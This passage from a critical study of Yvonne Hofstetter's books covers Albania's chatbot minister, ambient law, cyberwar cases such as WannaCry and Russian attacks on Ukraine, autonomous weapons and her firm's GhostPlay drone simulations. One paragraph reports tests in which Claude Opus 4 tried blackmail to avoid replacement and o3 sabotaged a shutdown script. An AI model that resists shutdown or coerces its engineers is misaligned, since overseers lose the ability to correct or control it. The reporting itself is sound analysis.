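Albania has come closest to giving Ai a real office. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed a chatbot called Diella as minister, put it in charge of public procurement and promised tenders without corruption. Albania's state IT agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026).

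In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors had the agency's director and deputy director placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Sula (2026) called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*. Rama kept Diella, and in September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

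The suspicions concern the people who ran the agency, not any decision by the chatbot, so the affair provides little evidence about whether a machine could govern well. Diella also shares little with Ai beyond the job title, and it was not trained on a simulation of Albania. The case is better evidence for Hofstetter's worry about accountability. Parliament can't usefully question a chatbot and no court can imprison it, so it is a convenient figurehead for a procurement system. Hasanaliaj (2026) asks in *Albania's AI Turn* who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Formally, Rama was in charge, because the decree on his new government made him responsible for Diella.

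### Law inside the device

Hofstetter's remedy is digital ambient law (*digitales Umgebungsrecht*), which builds legal protection into the digital environment. Ordinary law mostly works after a violation, when the victim notices it and goes to court. People who have been steered by a program usually don't notice, so they don't sue. Under ambient law, the device itself would make the violation difficult, as a heating sensor does when it keeps its readings in the house. The Dutch legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt had been working on "ambient law" for years before the book appeared. The General Data Protection Regulation contains a modest version of the idea, as it requires companies to design their systems with data protection in mind.

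A drawback of building rules into devices is that people may never get the chance to break a rule and argue in court that it was wrong, as they can with a rule on paper. Ambient law also resembles nudging, because both work by arranging people's surroundings. Ambient law has to differ in its procedure, with a parliament debating the rule in public and a court able to strike it down.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of protection can work against persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them. The chats covered 60 British policy questions, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them before. The notice weakened persuasion on all 60 by an estimated two points or more, whereas a simpler label did little. Requiring such a notice would be a small piece of ambient law and would cost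 much less than building a new internet.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if a system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Informed decision-making is close to what Hofstetter wants to protect, but the harm requirement leaves a large gap, because a covert chatbot that changes a few opinions on economic policy hardly does significant harm to any one user. The Act classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which imposes duties on their makers but does not ban the systems. The ban on manipulation also depends on somebody noticing it.

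In his October 2016 review for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Jens-Christian Rabe listed three more of Hofstetter's ideas: a wider right to sue machines, an end to free online services, and a second, public internet for Europe. He thought they sounded crazy in summary but less so in the book, and he found her trust in European politics almost touching. The Albanian case suggests that suing a machine would achieve little unless its operator had to pay.

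Rabe called "Das Ende der Demokratie" a very good book that puts the reader in a very bad mood. The publisher printed only the first half of that sentence in the paperback. Hofstetter told him that the publisher had also suggested the sensational title. Her own chapter heading, "Demokratie am Ende?", is more careful.

### The machine and its makers

In the preface, Hofstetter remarks that it is fashionable to speculate about a machine more intelligent than *Homo sapiens* that might end the species. She finds it much more pressing to ask what will become of free societies once people who hold power over others can use AI directly to exercise that power.

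The fable that follows is set in 2101. An old woman tells an archivist, who turns out to be a hologram, how the "Monopoly", a small group of experts, had promised that its machine would solve everything from cancer to climate change. Democracy ended in 2033. The machine's followers lived in comfort and under constant surveillance in the "Homeland", while its opponents had to move to the "Zone". The followers never revolted, because they wanted whatever the machine wanted. Then the machine got rid of the Monopoly, which had built it, and began disposing of the followers like used laboratory animals. It did not distinguish between real people and the simulated ones it had trained on.

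This is hard to reconcile with the preface. The order of events supports Hofstetter, since people abolish democracy first and the machine turns on them only after nobody can vote the Monopoly out. But the loss of control kills them, and a reader who takes the fable seriously can't treat that danger as a fashion. Even Scott's well-meant experiment comes close to it, since he imagines that Ai might recommend building a superintelligent artificial predator to destroy harmful apps and robots.

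In *Das Zerstörungspotenzial von Big Data und Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Demokratie* (2020), the Munich computer scientist Wolfgang Hesse sided with the view in the preface. He discussed Hofstetter's book in only one paragraph and quoted only its cover text, so his article hardly tests her argument. He relied more on the sociologist Thomas Wagner, who thinks the real danger is that humans give themselves up, rather than that robots seize power. Hesse doubted that anyone could determine when machines overtake human intelligence. A caste of technologists might therefore announce that it had happened and rule in the machines' name. Elections could continue as they do in Iran, with the machines as the final authority.

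Events have since weakened Hofstetter's ranking. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, when tested in a fictional scenario, often tried to blackmail the engineer responsible for replacing it. The same month, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's model o3 had sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Some researchers think better training and monitoring can fix such problems, while others want developers to stop building more powerful models. The tests used staged situations and do not show that any machine is about to dispose of its makers. But controlling the machine has become a practical problem for its developers, which Hofstetter's preface did not allow for.

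Hofstetter's own worry also remains. A company might decide that a model is too dangerous to release and use it only internally. That would not make the model safe, and it would leave some of the world's most capable machines to a few companies that voters cannot dismiss and that would somewhat resemble the Monopoly.

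## Digital conflict in "Der unsichtbare Krieg" (2019) and the company that followed

Hofstetter's first two books are about what companies and governments might do to their own customers and citizens. *Der unsichtbare Krieg* (Hofstetter, 2019) is about what states do to each other. She argues that digital technology has made hybrid threats an affordable substitute for war. These threats use espionage, sabotage or subversion to put pressure on a state while staying below open war.

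A digital attack costs much less than a military one, so even poor states with badly equipped armies can join in. Governments leave the work to hackers, trolls and bots, whom Hofstetter calls the state's private subcontractors, and then deny any involvement. A victim that cannot prove who attacked it will hesitate to strike back. Hofstetter thinks this keeps the risk of a hot war low, though she does not rule one out. In one of her examples, hackers stole the addresses of 500 million guests of the hotel chain Marriott. The hackers reportedly worked for the Chinese government, which denied it.

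Uncertainty about who carried out an attack also helps accusers. Osman (2022) remarked in *Láthatatlan háború*, a review of the Hungarian edition, that a theft at Marriott is an excellent opportunity to accuse China or whomever else one likes.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread to computers in 99 countries. It encrypted their files and demanded 300 dollars in bitcoin to unlock them. It struck British hospitals first, then the American logistics company FedEx, Russian banks and Russia's interior ministry. In Germany the ransom note appeared on the departure boards of railway stations.

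WannaCry got in through a flaw in Microsoft's Windows. The NSA had long known about the flaw and kept it secret, because security agencies collect such flaws so they can break into computers when they need to. Hackers call them zero days, since the manufacturer has had no days to repair them. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the NSA's information and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had already issued a repair in March. Hofstetter writes that the company had found the flaw itself, but the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had warned it after the theft. She also writes that WannaCry followed the publication within days, but it took four weeks. Millions of users had not installed the repair by then, although it had been available for about two months.

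Microsoft's chief lawyer, Brad Smith, compared the theft to the loss of some Tomahawk missiles. Unlike a missile, a stolen software flaw is useless against anyone who has installed a patch for it. But an agency that wants to use a flaw has to hide it from the manufacturer, which leaves hospitals in the agency's own country open to attack by anyone else who finds it.

Hofstetter is most practical when she explains why public bodies fail to update their software. Authorities often approve an X-ray machine or a weapon with one particular version of its software. A new version can void the approval, so the operator has to choose between a secure machine and an approved one. Such equipment may run for 20 years or longer. She does not know whether this conflict can be solved. She also criticizes authorities that still use Windows XP, but the security company Kaspersky found that nearly all the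 infected computers ran the newer Windows 7.

In December 2017 the American government blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack. The attack was cheap, and no country retaliated militarily. But it earned only about 140,000 dollars, and it also hit China and Russia, on which North Korea depends. Marcus Hutchins, a young British security researcher, stopped most of it within hours by triggering an off switch in the program.

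### War, law and hacking back

Hofstetter puts "cyberwar" in quotation marks because she doubts that it is war. She argues that war under international law requires a conflict between states, so hackers without a state's mandate cannot wage war in the strict sense. She therefore leaves criminals and terrorists out of her first chapter. Her statement that a war begins with a declaration is out of date, because the Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply to any armed conflict between states, declared or not.

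The harder problem is how much damage a digital attack must do to count as an "armed attack", against which the UN Charter allows a state to defend itself. Most lawyers judge a digital operation by whether its effects resemble those of a conventional weapon, and the effects of encrypting files hardly do. According to *Das Kampfführungsrecht im internationalen Cyberkrieg* (2018), states had not yet recognised any purely digital incident as an armed conflict. Ernst (2025), in *Cyberwarfare als Herausforderung für das humanitäre Völkerrecht*, still treats whether cyberattacks alone could start an armed conflict as one of the main concerns.

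Hofstetter suspects that war and peace have merged into a continuum, a standstill that could escalate at any time. This describes life under constant hacking fairly well, but it would be dangerous as a legal rule, because a government that counts data theft as war could claim the right to respond with missiles.

By contrast, she was cautious about hacking back, which means breaking into the attacker's computers in return. She had heard respectable programmers say they would wring a hacker's neck, and more and more companies wanted to retaliate themselves. The difficulty is attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. Suppose a hacker takes over a hospital's server in an allied country and uses it to attack a German power company. The power company sees the hospital's address, and if it strikes back at once, it may shut down the hospital. By Hofstetter's account, the FBI suspected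 even Hutchins, believing he knew the off switch because he had helped to write WannaCry. He had not, although he later pleaded guilty to writing an older program that stole bank passwords.

Attackers also plant false evidence. In February 2018, malware containing traces that pointed to North Korea crippled the organisers' network at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

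Governments have since become faster at attributing cyberattacks. The United States took seven months to blame North Korea for WannaCry, but Western governments took only eleven weeks to blame Russia for sabotaging the satellite operator Viasat in 2022. Deniability therefore protects attackers less than Hofstetter assumed. Attackers benefit more from mild responses, usually sanctions or an indictment, which a hacker in Moscow can ignore.

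### The election of 2016

Hofstetter calls Russia's attack on the 2016 American presidential campaign a masterpiece of subversion, and says the business models of Facebook and Twitter made it possible. Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democrats and had them published, while the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran social media accounts that posed as American.

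For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (2023), Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users repeatedly during the election campaign and matched their answers with the posts each person could have seen. In the last month, the average user was exposed to about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats and independents did, so the Russian campaign mostly reached people who hardly needed persuading. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

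This is good evidence against the idea that Russian tweets swung large numbers of voters. But the study did not cover Facebook or the stolen emails, which American newspapers and television reported on for weeks. Donald Trump's victory also depended on about 78,000 votes in three states, and a survey of this size could not detect such a small shift.

Hofstetter makes a stronger case about trust. In a passage that Osman quotes, Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, offers to help the American states protect their election systems. State officials angrily refuse because they suspect Washington of interfering. Trump then suggests in a television debate that there may have been no hacking. Eady and colleagues likewise think the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, in which case calling it a masterpiece helps Russia.

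### Cheap attacks on Ukraine

In an essay for *Cybersicherheit* (2023), by Wolfangel, Schabhüser and colleagues, the ETH Zurich researcher Lennart Maschmeyer used Russia's operations in Ukraine to test the claim that digital war is cheap. He writes that subversion is the perfect weapon in theory, but that in practice hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, where improving one makes the others worse. A hasty operation tends to be weak, and a program that spreads by itself does more damage but may hit the wrong targets.

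| Operation in 2022 | Preparation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Defaced websites, 14 January | A few weeks | Threatening messages on about 70 government sites |
| WhisperGate, mid-January | Up to nine months | Data erased on a handful of government systems |
| HermeticWiper, late February | Two months | Data erased on several hundred government systems |
| Viasat, 24 February | Probably at least a year | Satellite modems damaged across Europe |
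| Ukrtelecom, 28 March | One month | Most customers offline for 15 hours |

The attack on Viasat came closest to a military success. It began on the morning of the invasion and cut a satellite service that the Ukrainian army used. A Ukrainian official first spoke of a huge loss of communications but later said that the army had other channels. The German manufacturer Enercon also lost contact with thousands of wind turbines. The attack on Ukrtelecom, an apparent exception to the trade-off, was both quick and damaging, but it depended on the invasion. Part of the company's network lay in territory that Russian troops had occupied, and an employee there gave up the passwords under pressure.

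Maschmeyer's theory does not fit every case well. WhisperGate took up to three months longer than NotPetya, the Russian program that paralysed much of Ukraine's economy in 2017. He explains that NotPetya spread automatically, while the hackers behind WhisperGate had to break into each system separately and so kept control. That is plausible, but with three variables it is easy to find one that explains a disappointing result. The attack on Kyivstar in December 2023 fits the theory better. According to Ukraine's security service, hackers had been inside the country's largest mobile operator since at least May. They cut off some 24 million customers, many for days, without any visible effect on the front.

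Maschmeyer concludes that artillery and bombs are still better than cyberattacks at destroying infrastructure, and that Germany has more to fear from old-fashioned sabotage. In October 2022, unknown people cut cables in two places and stopped trains across northern Germany for about three hours. WannaCry, by contrast, had mainly disrupted the railway's display boards and ticket machines.

Digital attacks can still shift power if their aim is not conquest. Matthias Schulze, writing in the same journal issue, argues that many small operations can achieve more than a destructive attack that works only once. He cites the German company Solarworld, whose solar technology was stolen and soon turned up in cheaper Chinese products, although Chinese subsidies also contributed to its decline. North Korea hacks to finance its nuclear programme, and eight years after WannaCry the FBI blamed it for stealing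 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Digital attacks are therefore as cheap as Hofstetter says when the aim is theft, but they did not give Russia a cheap way to gain territory.

Her habit of treating espionage, sabotage and subversion together still looks sound. *Aufklären, Abschrecken, Verteidigen* (2026), a white paper from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), criticises Germany for having long treated hybrid attacks as unconnected incidents.

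### A ban or a jammer

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In 2018 Germany's governing parties promised to work for a worldwide ban, but Hofstetter gave it little chance, partly because of Germany's own position. Germany defined these weapons narrowly, as those whose critical functions are entirely outside human control. It said that such weapons did not yet exist, and it did not want to regulate them. A ban based on this definition would affect hardly any weapon that an army owns.

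Her doubts have proved justified so far. Government experts have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2017, but they decide by consensus, so a single state can block the result. Under their latest mandate, which ran until a review conference in November 2026, they were to produce "elements of an instrument", not necessarily a treaty. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on further talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The United States voted against the next resolution a year later. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but at the end of that year no treaty banned these weapons.

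Hofstetter asks whether electronic countermeasures, rather than law, might be the solution. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to its pilot, which a jammer can break. Both sides in Ukraine have used jammers on a huge scale. They have also adapted by steering drones through long fibre-optic cables or adding software that follows a target over the last stretch after the link fails. Jamming can still protect soldiers from many drones, but it is a poor substitute for a ban because it gives armies a reason to build the autonomy that a ban is meant to prevent.

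### Profit, power and Europe

According to Hofstetter, companies in the West use AI to become more competitive, while China and Russia use it for political and military control of economically important resources. She describes the conflict between these political systems as one between neoliberalism and a Chinese dream of world domination.

Osman considers this a strong simplification. He argues that the United States could never neglect its military, that China pursues very practical goals, and that both sides will use AI for weapons and business. He complains that India hardly appears in the book. Google gave up a Pentagon project on drone footage in 2018 after its staff protested, which fits Hofstetter's contrast. But in July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each received a Pentagon contract worth up to 200 million dollars, which supports Osman's first point.

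In her account, Europe stands between the two systems, and Trump's America no longer wants to guarantee its security. She quotes Sigmar Gabriel, a former German foreign minister, who said Europe would have a hard time as the only vegetarian in a world of carnivores. Hofstetter does not want Europe to give up its commitment to peace. She asks whether it can develop a world policy of its own and thinks new technology could help. The title of her last chapter, "Nur bedingt abwehrbereit" (Only Partly Ready to Defend), alludes to a famous *Spiegel* article of 1962 about the weakness of the West German armed forces.

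### 21strategies

In 2020 Hofstetter co-founded 21strategies, which sells AI for decisions under uncertainty to commercial and military customers. One use is currency hedging, which is again a control strategy. A company that expects dollars in six months, for example, has to decide how many to sell today at a fixed rate.

In January 2023 the German arms maker HENSOLDT agreed to take a minority stake in 21strategies. HENSOLDT, which makes radars and other sensors, expected the start-up to help with sensor management and electronic warfare, according to *HENSOLDT and 21strategies Collaborate on Next-Generation AI for Defense Systems* (Macey, 2023). HENSOLDT emerged in 2017 from the defence electronics business of Airbus, the successor of EADS. By Hofstetter's account, many data fusion physicists had not wanted to join EADS.

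Hofstetter said at the time that her team had worked for military research laboratories and was making its technology available for defence "once again". She called currency and commodity hedging "a national security and preparedness issue". She also promised systems that would meet "our clients' requirements for the legal and ethical compliance of AI".

The company's best-documented military project is GhostPlay, a simulated battlefield on which learning machines develop tactics by playing attackers and defenders against each other. Christian Brandlhuber, the company's chief technology officer and earlier a co-founder of Teramark, co-wrote *Free jazz on the battlefield* (Borchert, Brandlhuber and colleagues, 2022), a study of GhostPlay in air defence. *Erfolg braucht Taktik*, a later paper by Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal, describes work with the German army's development office. Funding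 came from a research centre of the armed forces that the EU finances through its pandemic recovery fund.

The army wanted to know how drones launched alongside helicopters could defeat enemy air defences. The developers used free surveying data to model an area of Bavarian countryside, including the vegetation, because the drones were supposed to fly at treetop height. They then ran more than 1.2 million scenarios. A swarm of 12 to 16 drones that divided the tasks among themselves was more likely to succeed than 100 drones that could not cooperate.

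The drones also learned to search less predictably than in parallel lines. Suppose planners think there is a 40 per cent chance that an anti-aircraft gun stands in a certain wood, and a drone flying over the wood would spot the gun four times out of five if it were there. If the drone sees nothing, the chance falls to about 12 per cent rather than zero, because the drone may have missed the gun. The chances for all other positions rise, and the drone plans its route accordingly.

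These are the developers' own results, and they depend on how realistically the developers modelled the enemy. On 2 May 2024, however, real drones flew parts of the tactic in a live demonstration at the Erding air base.

### The critic as supplier

Hofstetter warned against machines that turn data into decisions and now sells such machines to the armed forces. This is a smaller change of position than it sounds. The Pirate Security Conference, where she lectured in 2019, describes her employers since 1999 as software firms working on automated trading and on systems for the arms industry. She had never called the technology bad in itself, and had long wanted Europe to build its own. She objected mainly to treating citizens like objects in an airspace, and GhostPlay deals with actual airspace objects. KAS, the political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, also offers a serious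 argument for such work. It holds that only AI can repel attacks that use AI, but that humans must remain responsible.

The objection is stronger when applied to her interests. In 2019 Hofstetter suggested that electronic warfare might be a better answer to autonomous weapons than a ban, and by 2023 her company had a partner that wanted its help with electronic warfare. She may well have believed the argument and then acted on it. According to Rise of AI's *Prof. Yvonne Hofstetter*, she has also represented Germany since 2023 on NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which works on standards for the responsible use of AI. Such boards need people who understand the technology, but a supplier who helps write the standards has a conflict of interest even if the standards are good.

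A promise to meet clients' requirements is also weaker than the digital ambient law Hofstetter had proposed in 2016, because it lets an army or an arms maker decide what counts as ethical. This matters in practice for GhostPlay. Borchert and colleagues write that a mixed swarm using their tactics can find and attack enemy targets, adding "autonomously" in brackets. They do not say whether a human would have to approve each attack.
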